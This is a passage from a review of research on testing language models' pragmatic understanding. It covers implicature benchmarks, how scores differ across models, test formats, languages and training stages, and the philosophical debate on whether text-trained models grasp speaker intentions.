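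A preference for "a" could explain the negative figures more simply. When the context required "the", most models judged the sentences almost perfectly but often produced "a" instead. When the context required "a", many models produced it nearly every time, but some judged the sentences less accurately. Combining the two types of item could make correct judgements seem associated with wrong word choices, even if neither affected the other. Calculating Δ separately for each type would test this.

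In another task, models responded to political questions based on a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 38% of its responses to one set of questions, but it correctly judged whether a response accepted or rejected the assumption 63% of the time. On this set, Δ was +56 points, so the two abilities did seem to be related here. However, some of the advantage in judging probably came from the judging prompt, which stated the false assumption explicitly, unlike the original question.

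In the third task, logical deduction, several models often failed to give an answer in the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge for this reason, while GPT-5 scored 100% in both roles. None of the three tasks tested implicature, so the size of the gap for exchanges like Esther and Juan's is still unknown.

### Changing the question before the remark

A test can also avoid relying on one correct answer by varying the context and measuring how much the answers change. "It's small" suggests "not tiny" more strongly in reply to "Toby's house is tiny, right?" than in reply to "Have you been to Toby's house?" The first question mentions "tiny", so a listener notices that the speaker avoided the word.

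In *Expectations in implicatures*, Ginige Batlle and Rohde used such pairs to compare 35 people with 59 separate runs of ChatGPT 5.2. They also tested manner implicatures. In one item, Ethan is asked either whether John's haircut is any good or "Anything new with John?", and he replies that it looks as if someone went to John's head "with electric-powered cutting implements". Respondents rated whether Ethan could be conveying that the haircut looks bad.

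The preceding question affected both people's and ChatGPT's answers. People's answers shifted by similar amounts for scalar and manner implicatures, while ChatGPT's shifted more sharply for manner implicatures and stayed comparatively stable for scalar ones. Ginige Batlle and Rohde conclude that the model relies on surface cues, and that words like "small" trigger the inference largely regardless of context.

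The different shifts are good evidence that ChatGPT did not use context quite as people did, but the reason is less certain. Its answers to the scalar items may have had little room to move because they were already close to one end of the scale. A tendency to say "yes" would also affect the two types of implicature in opposite ways, because "yes" counted as drawing the manner implicature and "no" counted as drawing the scalar one. The 59 runs measure one model precisely, but they do not vary as 59 people would.

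### Matching the format to the claim

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models*, combine multiple-choice questions, probability scoring and open-ended answers. Using several formats on the same items makes it possible to tell a difficult inference from a difficult format. When a study can use only one, the choice should depend on what the researchers want to claim:

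| Claim about the model | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It can identify the usual reading when asked | Multiple choice, with a key that nearly all people agree on | Reverse the options, and repeat the test without the remark, as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did |
| It interprets remarks as people do | The share of each answer, item by item | Give people and models the same question and options |
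| It uses context as people do | The same remark in different contexts | Compare the size of the shift, and leave room for answers to move both ways |
| It can explain what a speaker meant | Open-ended explanations | Rate the interpretation separately from the quality of the writing |
| It can communicate well itself | Replies that the model writes | Ask readers what they understood, without telling them what the model was supposed to convey |

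Comparing answers item by item requires many more people than most of these studies had. If 60% of people would give a particular answer to an item, an estimate from 20 people, as in Kang's analysis, has a margin of error of about 21 points. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 92 people per item. Ying and colleagues had about ten responses per item, which is enough to show that the keys are unreliable overall but too few to measure how people divide on any one remark.

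## Do results conflict because the models differ or because the tests differ?

Suppose one research group reports that model A scored 80% on a pragmatics test, and another reports that model B scored 60% on a different test. At least three explanations fit these results. Each row of the table shows what the full set of scores might look like under one of them:

| Explanation | A on test 1 | B on test 1 | A on test 2 | B on test 2 |
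|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is better on both tests | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Test 1 is easier for both models | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| The ranking depends on the test | 80% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The two published scores, A on test 1 and B on test 2, are the same in every row. Only the two missing scores can tell the explanations apart, so somebody has to give both tests to both models. Statisticians call this crossing the models with the tests, and they write each score as

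score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the test + interaction + chance,

where the interaction is whatever depends on the particular pairing of model and test. With two models and two tests, one can measure it as

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂),

which is zero in the first two rows and 40 points in the last.

Running the same test again doesn't replace the missing scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, uses invented data to show that a model can answer the same prompt almost identically every time and still disagree with other models, or with its own answers to a reworded prompt.

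### Eight models on the same material

Cao, Korhonen and Liu crossed models with several features of a test in *PILAPS*. They gave eight models 943 multiple-choice items in English and 943 in Chinese. In each language there were:

- 165 written scenarios adapted from PragMega, covering seven kinds of inference;
- 718 short yes-or-no exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used;
- 60 longer passages of dialogue from a television comedy, covering humour, irony and broken maxims.

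The Chinese scenarios and yes-or-no exchanges are versions of the English ones, with names, idioms and cultural references changed where necessary. The researchers chose the dialogue separately for each language, using *The Big Bang Theory* for English and the series *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese.

The researchers also used three prompting methods, each in three wordings: a plain prompt that asked only for an answer, a chain-of-thought prompt, and a theory-of-mind prompt. The theory-of-mind prompt asked the model to first describe what the people in the scene thought, felt or intended. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or reduced it as much as possible, so it would not interfere with the comparison.

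With the plain prompts, accuracy on the English written scenarios ranged from 57.4% for Llama-3.2-3B to 97.5% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Both models answered the same items, so differences in the material cannot explain this 40-point gap. However, these are the worst and best of the eight models, and two picked at random differ by about 17 points on average across all the English tasks.

These are the plain-prompt scores in more detail. The first three columns are for English, and the written scenarios in the first column are only those about humour, irony and broken maxims, which the dialogue also covers:

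| Model | Written scenarios | Dialogue | Yes-or-no exchanges | All tasks, English | All tasks, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 65.8% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 72.8% | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 64.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 39.4% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
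| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 41.1% | 75.1% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.9% | 35.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 62.6% | 51.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 65.1% | 49.6% | 70.4% | 66.8% | 63.5% |

### Dialogue was harder for every model

The average score fell by 15.5 points in English and 13 in Chinese from the written scenarios to the dialogue. The English drop is larger in the paper's own summary columns, from 73.6% to 54.8%, but those columns average over different kinds of inference. For example, the written set includes indirect requests, on which the models averaged 87%, and the dialogue set has none.

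The drop ranged from 7.6 points for Qwen3-4B to 27.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. With only about 60 items of each type, differences of this size between models could be due to chance. The models' ranking stayed much the same.

By this formula, differences between models account for 82% of the variation among these 16 English scores, the difference between scenarios and dialogue for 15%, and interaction and chance together for 3%. These shares depend on which models are included. Without Gemini and DeepSeek, the two strongest, the models' share falls to 47% and the share for scenarios versus dialogue rises to 44%. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a similar contrast outside pragmatics, where differences between models accounted for 76.6% of the variation in one group of models and 38.5% in another. Such percentages describe a particular set of models and tests and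 can't be applied to the whole literature.

Even which model the change of material affected most depends on the measure. Gemini's accuracy fell by 11.9 points and Llama-3-8B's by 8.9. The contrast is much larger in relative terms, because Gemini's error rate rose about ninefold, from 1.4% to 13.3%, while Llama-3-8B's rose by only about a sixth. An interaction between model and material can therefore appear, disappear or change size depending on whether one counts points or compares error rates. A change in the models' ranking is safer evidence of an interaction, because it doesn't depend on the scale.

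To check that the dialogue items were solvable, the researchers gave them to ten native speakers of each language, who scored 76.7% in English and 82.5% in Chinese. Most models scored lower, so how hard the items are for people cannot fully explain the models' low scores. But these participants did not answer the written scenarios, so we don't know how much harder people found the dialogue.

Scores on the humour items could also reflect familiarity with the scripts they came from. In one item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and Daniel tells him to look on the bright side. Asked what the bright side is, Daniel replies, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." This answer is scored as correct because it is the line in the script. People chose the original punchline 66% of the time in English, and Gemini chose it 78% of the time. The researchers replaced the characters' names and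 condensed the scenes but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model that had seen the scripts in training might recognise a line. PragMega and the yes-or-no collection are also public, so familiarity could have raised scores on any part of the test.

### When the ranking changes

The language of the test changed the models' ranking. In English, the larger Llama-3.3-70B beat Qwen3-8B by about eight points across all tasks, but in Chinese, Qwen3-8B won by eight. Two studies could therefore disagree about which model is better at pragmatics because one tested only in English and the other only in Chinese.

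Cao and colleagues describe this as a difference between models developed mainly in a Chinese-language context and those developed mainly in an English-language one. On average, the Chinese group gained 3.3 points when the test changed from English to Chinese, and the English group lost 9.7. Gemini belongs to the English group but lost less than one point, while the three Llama models lost between 11 and 15. The pattern therefore mostly reflects the Llama models' weakness in Chinese. The researchers caution that they cannot separate a model's origin from other features of its family.

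The yes-or-no exchanges changed the order even more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came second on the written scenarios and the dialogue but sixth on the English exchanges. Qwen3-4B, sixth on the written scenarios, came second on the exchanges, more than nine points ahead of DeepSeek. With 718 items, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. When these exchanges are compared with the written scenarios in the table, the share of the variation due to interaction and chance rises from 3% to 32%.

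Part of that increase comes from the format. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no exchanges right but only a fifth or a quarter of the scenarios, so the weaker models' scores look better on the exchanges. This narrows the gaps between models but does not put a weaker model ahead. DeepSeek also does not seem to be generally poor at indirect answers, since it got 76.7% of the Chinese versions right, compared with 65.8% of the English ones. The paper does not explain this difference.

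Interactions of this kind are common outside pragmatics too. In *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of language models on multilingual benchmarks, models typically differed from the overall average by about six points, but a model's advantage or disadvantage on a particular benchmark was typically about 12 points. Differences between repeated runs seem to matter less. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each of 12 models 30 times on six reasoning tasks. The particular run accounted for only 0.6% of the variation, far less than item difficulty or the pairing of models with tasks, though about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained.

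Some changes in ranking come from the scoring method rather than the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked four open models science questions with 12 versions of a prompt and compared the models' rankings across versions. When the researchers scored the probabilities of the answer options, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.30. When another language model judged whether the written answers were right, the correlation was 0.92. The models were apparently much more consistent than they had seemed under probability scoring.

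### The effects of prompting method and wording

The prompts in *PILAPS* had small effects compared with the differences between models. Averaged over all models, tasks and both languages, chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy by 0.5 points and theory-of-mind prompts raised it by 2.2. For individual models, the effects ranged from a loss of 3.1 points (Qwen3-8B in Chinese, with chain-of-thought) to a gain of 7.0 (Llama-3-8B in Chinese, with theory-of-mind). Gemini's accuracy fell slightly with both methods in both languages, but it had little room to improve.

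The effect of a method also depended on the task. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the yes-or-no exchanges by 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. On the written scenarios and the dialogue, it changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.6 points. The theory-of-mind prompts raised accuracy on dialogue by 3.3 points in English and 5.9 in Chinese, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that these prompts helped more on dialogue than on the other tasks.

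Wording mattered least. Average scores differed by only 0.3 points among the three plain prompts, 1.5 among the chain-of-thought prompts, and 1.6 among the theory-of-mind prompts. These figures are averages over eight models, so a wording that helped some models and hurt others would barely change them.

The most successful theory-of-mind wording asked what the speaker thinks, feels or intends "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". The other two asked about intentions or mental states without mentioning literal meaning. This may be more than a change of wording. Kishore argues that two prompts are versions of the same test only if they ask for the same judgement, and that a paraphrase with an added criterion is a different test. By that standard, the most successful prompt is a different test from the other two, because it tells the model to look past the literal words.

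These are the sizes of the effects side by side:

| What changes | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model, on English written scenarios | up to 40 points |
| From written scenarios to dialogue, in English | −27.3 to −7.6 points |
| From English to Chinese, over all tasks | −14.9 to +5.0 points |
| From the plain prompt to another method, over all tasks | −3.1 to +7.0 points |
| The wording of a method, averaged over all models | 0.3 to 1.6 points |

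The table covers too narrow a range of prompts to show that prompts are unimportant in general. In other experiments, the prompts that produced the largest gains explained a theory or stated the relevant rule, and none of the prompts here did either. They also all ended in the same kind of multiple-choice question, so the experiment didn't test whether results change when researchers measure a model's probabilities instead of asking it questions.

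The prompts also had a slight effect on the kinds of mistakes that models made. Most of the wrong options carry a label for the type of mistake, so the researchers could count how many errors were literal readings. These are the literal readings as a share of all classifiable errors:

| Material | Plain | Chain of thought | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English written scenarios | 78.9% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
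| Chinese written scenarios | 66.0% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| English dialogue | 52.4% | 54.7% | 50.7% |
| Chinese dialogue | 47.0% | 50.9% | 46.2% |

Prompting models to reason step by step raised the literal share in all four comparisons, and prompting them to think about the speaker lowered it. The direction agrees with the Korean results on chain-of-thought prompting, but the changes here are small. A smaller literal share also doesn't mean that a model understood more, because with the theory-of-mind prompts, some wrong answers on the written scenarios changed from the literal reading to an incorrect non-literal one.

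On dialogue, literal errors made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's for all three kinds of inference in both languages. The difference was largest for irony in Chinese, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. People made only 20 errors on those items, so their 15% is three answers.

### The same tests at different stages of training

Comparing different models on one test shows that they perform differently but not why, because models such as Gemini and Llama differ in size, data, training and much else. Comparing versions of the same model before and after a stage of training narrows the possible causes. Ruis and colleagues did this with Cohere's base model and its instruction-tuned version.

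Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, did the same with several open model families. Their test, ALTPRAG, presents two replies to the same remark. For example, a colleague leaving work on a Friday is asked, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is frank and the second is playful. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why somebody might prefer it to the other.

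GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept only those that all three approved. This left 650 pairs, or 1,300 items with each pair in both orders. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the tested models' explanations out of ten and compared explanations from different training stages. These are the shares of comparisons that the later stage won:

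| Model | Supervised fine-tuning against base | Preference tuning against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

Base models with seven or eight billion parameters already scored about 6 out of 10, and scores after preference tuning were generally 8 or higher. The items and the prompt format stayed the same, so training must have caused most of these differences.

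It is less clear how much of the improvement is in pragmatic competence. Preference tuning can also improve a model's writing, and well-written explanations score higher on this test. Two trained annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's judgements on samples of the answers, but they may have preferred good writing too.

Results from Kou and colleagues show why the choice of test matters even when only the training changes. The Llama models in the table were trained with the Tülu-3 recipe, and its preference tuning improved the 8B model's explanations in 68% of comparisons. In the experiments on "some", preference tuning with the same recipe made the model's readings much more literal. Depending on which test they used, a researcher would conclude that preference tuning either improves or damages pragmatic competence. The two studies may not have used the same versions of the model, but the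 results are a plausible example of one change in training having opposite effects on two tests.

Yu and colleagues also gave newer base models the yes-or-no exchanges from Ruis and colleagues, in the same zero-shot setup:

| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.7% |
| OPT-13B | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 75.5% |

The scores for GPT-3 and OPT come from the original study. OLMo-2-7B scores 14 points higher than GPT-3 with a small fraction of its parameters and no instruction tuning, so the near-chance scores of base models in 2022 do not apply to base models in general. Some of the gain may come from newer training texts that include the test exchanges.

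### Training a model to consider what the speaker could have said

A more direct experiment trained models on the comparison at the centre of Grice's account, between what a speaker said and what she could have said instead. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, did this without human-written training data. The procedure for Qwen3-14B had four steps:

1. The model wrote 6,000 short scenes with a question and an answer, and the researchers kept the 3,000 that the model itself rated as most likely to be good.
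2. It answered these questions with a prompt that told it to reason counterfactually: if the speaker had meant X, she would probably have said Y, but she said Z, so she more likely means W.
3. The researchers removed that prompt and trained the model to give the same reasoning and answers without it, using only answers that the original model had judged correct.
4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to the questions.

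A control version went through the same steps with a prompt that asked for pragmatic reasoning in general and didn't mention alternatives. The tests were PragMega, the yes-or-no exchanges, and questions about metonymy, such as whether "blue jacket" refers to a sailor:

| Version of Qwen3-14B | PragMega | Yes-or-no exchanges | Metonymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
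| Control training | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Counterfactual training | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Counterfactual training raised the average by 5.5 points and control training by 3.0, so more than half of the gain did not depend on comparing alternatives. On PragMega, the two trained versions differed by only two questions out of about 170, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the training works at all is stronger, because the average gain was 4.9 points over three separate training runs and between 5.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

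As one would expect, the training also reduced literal or superficial readings. On PragMega, the number of errors that a language model labelled this way fell from 30 to 15. Errors in which the model being tested inferred more than the context supported did not decrease.

In this experiment, training turned an effect of the prompt into an effect of the model. Before training, the counterfactual instructions were part of the prompt. After training, the model reasoned in a similar way without them, so a later study would count its higher score as a difference between models. The main comparison doesn't include the untrained model with the counterfactual prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the gain the prompt alone would have produced.

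### How much of the conflict each source explains

Scores rose from near chance in the earliest studies to high in recent ones mostly because the models got better. The strongest evidence is that base models improved from 57.7% to 75.5% on the same exchanges, with no new test or more helpful prompt to explain the gain. Model scores in *PILAPS* also span 40 points, so a study of small open models and a study of the strongest commercial ones will reach different conclusions even with identical tests.

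Differences between models cannot explain why the same model scores very differently across studies. Qwen3-8B got 67.0% of the English yes-or-no exchanges right in *PILAPS* and 80.3% in the tests by Park and colleagues before any extra training. This 13-point gap is more than twice the average gain from counterfactual training. Park and colleagues let the model reason before answering, but *PILAPS* did not. Kou and colleagues found that reasoning raised this model's accuracy on such exchanges by 6.5 points, so it may explain about half of the gap, although that increase could be due to chance. The prompts and the exact items also differed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

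The most extreme contrasts come mainly from differences in what the tests ask. Gemini Flash-Lite went from 0% to 100% on the sentences about melting butter without any change to the model. The wording of an otherwise identical request is a much weaker explanation, since the differences in *PILAPS* were only 0.3 to 1.6 points, though individual models may be more sensitive to wording than the average.

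The pairing of model and test matters most when researchers disagree about whether a method helps. Thinking made most models read "some" more literally but had the opposite effect on a few, and in Cho's experiment, switching from measuring probabilities to asking questions affected Flan-T5 and Qwen2 differently. In such cases, there is no general answer to whether reasoning helps, and a study of one model family can't show whether it helps another.

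The evidence isn't enough to calculate how much of the whole conflict comes from the models and how much from the tests. The shares calculated from *PILAPS* changed greatly when two models were left out or a different pair of tests was compared, and its prompts and answer format cover only a small part of the range used in the literature. A fuller answer would require testing old and new models on the same items, using both plain prompts and prompts that state a theory, with reasoning on and off. The tests would need to score the models' answers and, where possible, their probabilities. They would also need several hundred items for each kind of inference, because 20 dialogue items on irony are too few to show whether two models respond differently to a prompt.

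## Would success on these tests show that a model understands speakers?

"The model understands speakers" can stand for claims of very different strength, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It passes one test with one prompt | A score it could not reach by favouring one option or by guessing without the remark |
| It passes across wordings and settings | Success on the same inferences in other formats, and on items where the speaker cancels them |
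| It gets there by considering what the speaker could have said | Readings that change when the speaker's alternatives change |
| It grasps the speaker's intention | Readings that change with what the speaker knows and wants, while the words stay the same |

A model that had only learned that "some" usually goes with "not all" might satisfy the first row and much of the second. Philosophers disagree mainly about the fourth row, and some doubt that a model trained on text could ever satisfy it.

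### What a single prompt can show

A test result is evidence of an ability only if it is more likely with the ability than without it. In terms of odds,

odds(ability | result) = odds(ability) × *P*(result | ability) / *P*(result | no ability).

The scores of 0% and 100% in the experiment on melting butter both have a ratio near 1. A model with the ability could still have scored 0% with the plain prompt, and a model without it could have scored 100% by following the rule in the other prompt.

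Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always inferring from a failure that the ability is missing. They describe three ways in which a model can fail despite having the ability:

- The task may require an additional skill, such as making explicit judgements about grammar.
- The model may have too little room to compute. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more.
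- One process may interfere with another. Some networks had already formed a general method for a kind of arithmetic while memorised answers were still spoiling their test results.

Any failure could be explained away by blaming something other than a missing ability. To test such an explanation, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle, without supplying the answer, and see whether the score rises. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example of each outcome. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists measured only where infants looked, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky,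 sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a missing ability the better explanation.

Success on a test does not show an ability if the test can be passed without it, as when a student cheats. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite a case in which the language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items, so that particular words no longer predicted the answers.

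Cho goes further and doubts that models have a stable pragmatic competence that a single test could capture, because a model's probabilities and its prompted answers often disagreed about scalar implicatures. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one test, but it is weaker evidence against a stable competence. Two poor measures of a stable ability can also disagree, and both of Cho's had flaws, such as a pragmatic option that always came first. People's answers depend on the format too, as Jasbi and colleagues found with "or", yet this hardly shows that adults have no stable understanding of the word. Cho's doubt would be better supported if the two measures still disagreed without these flaws.

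### How much help do people get?

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", meaning that neither side should fail because of a constraint the other does not face. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison that was unfair in this way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

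People need much less help with implicatures than models do. The annotators who checked the yes-or-no exchanges for Ruis and colleagues mostly agreed with the answer key, presumably without being taught Grice's theory. But people do get help with the test. They read instructions, and someone who answers dozens of similar items can work out what the researchers are looking for. A model that receives each item in a separate prompt can't learn from earlier items, so it seems fair to give it an example or two to show the form of the answer.

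Giving a model a summary of Grice's theory is harder to justify as equal treatment. GPT-4o exceeded the human average in Sato and colleagues' experiment when it was given that summary, but the human participants presumably did not see it. A fairer comparison would give it to both. If the summary helped people as much as it helped the models, it would probably be clarifying the task for both groups. If it helped only the models, it might be supplying something that people already have.

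Researchers can also impose a machine's constraints on people. Some image-recognition networks confidently label visual noise as a familiar object, such as a crossword puzzle, because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The same experiment could be run with the plain prompt about melting butter. People who had to choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" might well choose "neutral" too.

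The human standard can be too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Ying and colleagues found that people often disagree with the answer keys, so requiring a model to match every answer would hold it to a standard that people do not meet.

Firestone's proposal requires deciding which constraints are incidental, which is harder for pragmatics than for grammar. Answering questions about sentences is clearly a separate skill from knowing how verbs agree. But when GPT-5 answers a question about Mary's promise by strict logic, it is less clear what has failed. One could blame the question for not specifying which reading to use, yet people usually choose the conversational reading without being told to, and knowing when to do so is arguably part of pragmatic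 competence. A prompt that specifies the reading removes an obstacle, but it also removes part of what the test should measure.

### Considering what the speaker could have said

For the third claim, it helps to have an exact account of how alternatives affect interpretation. The Rational Speech Act framework provides one. It imagines a literal listener *L*₀, a speaker *S* who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener *L*₁ who reasons about the speaker. In a simple version that ignores the effort of speaking, for a message *m* and an utterance *u*:

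*L*₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*m*) if *u* is true of *m*, and 0 otherwise,

*S*(*u* | *m*) ∝ *L*₀(*m* | *u*),

*L*₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *m*) *P*(*m*).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose that a speaker can say only "some" or "all", and that the truth is equally likely to be "some but not all" or "all". The literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of ½. If all is true, the speaker therefore prefers "all" to "some" by two to one, and says "some" only a third of the time. If only some is true, she always says "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" concludes that "not all" has a probability of

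1 / (1 + ⅓) = ¾.

Now suppose she is filling in a form with only two boxes, "none" and "some". She has to tick "some" in both cases, so the probability of "not all" falls back to ½. A model that accounts for alternatives should change its reading in the same way, while one that has only learned to associate "some" with "not all" would not. Ginige Batlle and Rohde's experiment came close to this test by mentioning the stronger word in the preceding question, but ChatGPT's scalar readings may have been too close to one extreme to shift much.

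The staged procedure built by Tsvilodub and colleagues is weaker evidence for the third claim. It shows that a language model can supply the parts of a Gricean inference when a program runs the stages in order, but not that the model goes through those stages when it answers a single prompt.

#### What steering adds

A model's internal states could in principle show how it reached an answer. In the steering experiment, Cho used sets of three sentences for each of 121 word pairs, such as:

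- "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun."
- "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun."
- "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun."

Cho recorded each model's internal representation of every sentence, a long list of numbers. Subtracting the "all" representation from the "not all" one gave a direction *v*, which Cho estimated from three sets per word pair. Cho then shifted the representation *h* of the "some" sentence along that direction:

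*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* is the strength of the shift. The reading counted as pragmatic if *h*′ was more similar to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence. Such readings were rare before steering and much more common afterwards in all four models. Cho concludes that the models' representations encode differences in the strength of implicatures, and that steering can recover them.

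The rise in pragmatic readings does not support much of this conclusion, because it follows almost automatically from the method. Let *d* be the difference between an item's own "not all" and "all" representations. If those two representations have about the same magnitude, the reading counts as pragmatic when

*h* · *d* + *α*(*v* · *d*) > 0.

The dot product measures how much two directions agree. Since *v* comes from the same kind of difference as *d*, the two should usually agree. A large enough *α* then makes the reading "pragmatic" regardless of what the model knows about implicatures. The direction may also mostly represent negation, because "not" is the main difference between the sentences. Repeating the experiment with a direction taken from "The movie is not long" and "The movie is long" would test this.

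Cho also shifted extracted copies of the representations, so the study didn't test whether the shift would change the models' answers. It would be more informative to shift the representations while the model processes the sentence, and then ask it what the speaker meant. If the shift changed the model's reading of "some" but not its reading of equally long sentences without an implicature, that would be better evidence that the model uses this information to interpret speakers.

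Another problem is that Cho applied different steering strengths to different grades of word pair. The pair "warm" and "hot" is in the second-strongest of the five grades, although Cho also cites it as a pair that rarely produces an implicature. Steering isn't needed to test whether the models represent these differences. One could compare the unsteered representations of the word pairs with how often people draw each inference.

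### Do implicature tests require theory of mind?

Lombardi and Lenci propose that some implicatures require only pragmatic competence, while others appear to require the listener to attribute an intention to the speaker. If so, a model could pass some tests of implicature without theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions, even though, in Grice's account, an implicature depends on what the speaker means.

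Their examples make this plausible. "He turned on the switch and the motor started" suggests that the switch started the motor, and a reader may need only general knowledge about motors to infer that. To recognise irony, a listener usually has to judge whether the speaker could believe what she said. Lombardi and Lenci therefore compare their implicature items with 64 false-belief tasks (in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue), 24 irony tasks and 40 conventional indirect requests.

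If a model did well on the motor sentence and similar items but badly on false-belief items, its success on the motor sentence and similar items would be poor evidence of theory of mind. If models that did well on one kind also did well on the other, the result would be ambiguous, because stronger models tend to do better at most things. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) argues that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning are functionally integrated in language models. Even if they are, a model may be able to solve a particular item without using both.

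High scores on theory-of-mind tests don't prove that a model understands speakers either. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites work in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on irony. Critics responded that the model might have seen the tests in training. The overview also questions whether a test that is valid for people is valid for a model. The same doubt applies when models fail, since many errors in one study came from misunderstanding the situation rather than failing to represent what someone believed.

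A more direct test is to change what the speaker knows while keeping her words the same. When Kou and colleagues tried this with "some", most models barely changed their interpretations, but gpt-oss-120b changed its interpretations a great deal. This is evidence that at least one model takes a speaker's knowledge into account. The test doesn't cover what speakers want, which matters when someone tries to spare a poet's feelings by saying that "some" people hated the poem.

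### Can a model learn intentions from text?

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. For them, understanding is the process of getting from the expression to the intent. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. On this view, text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text can't learn how they relate to intents.

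Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages without ever seeing the things they write about. When it impersonates one of them, its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

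Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, objects that outputs from GPT-2 cannot support a general conclusion about later models. This undermines Bender and Koller's illustration more than their argument, which is about what text contains. A stronger reply is that Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that label relations between texts, or from dialogue that records whether communication succeeded. Developers have since trained chat models on people's judgements of which reply is better, which arguably provides such a signal.

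That reply does not apply to base models. Yu and colleagues tested one, OLMo-2-32B, and it scored well above chance on the yes-or-no exchanges. Bender and Koller could accept this score, because they allow that a system can learn "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning" and do well on tests that don't require perfection. But they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Success in situations unlike anything in the training text would therefore be evidence against their prediction.

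Other philosophers reject this definition of meaning. According to Gubelmann, whose argument Gvoždiak summarises, words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, and those norms leave traces in text that a model can learn. This is plausible for an exchange like Esther and Juan's, because people often write about invitations and excuses. It is less convincing for a remark that depends on what both speakers can see.

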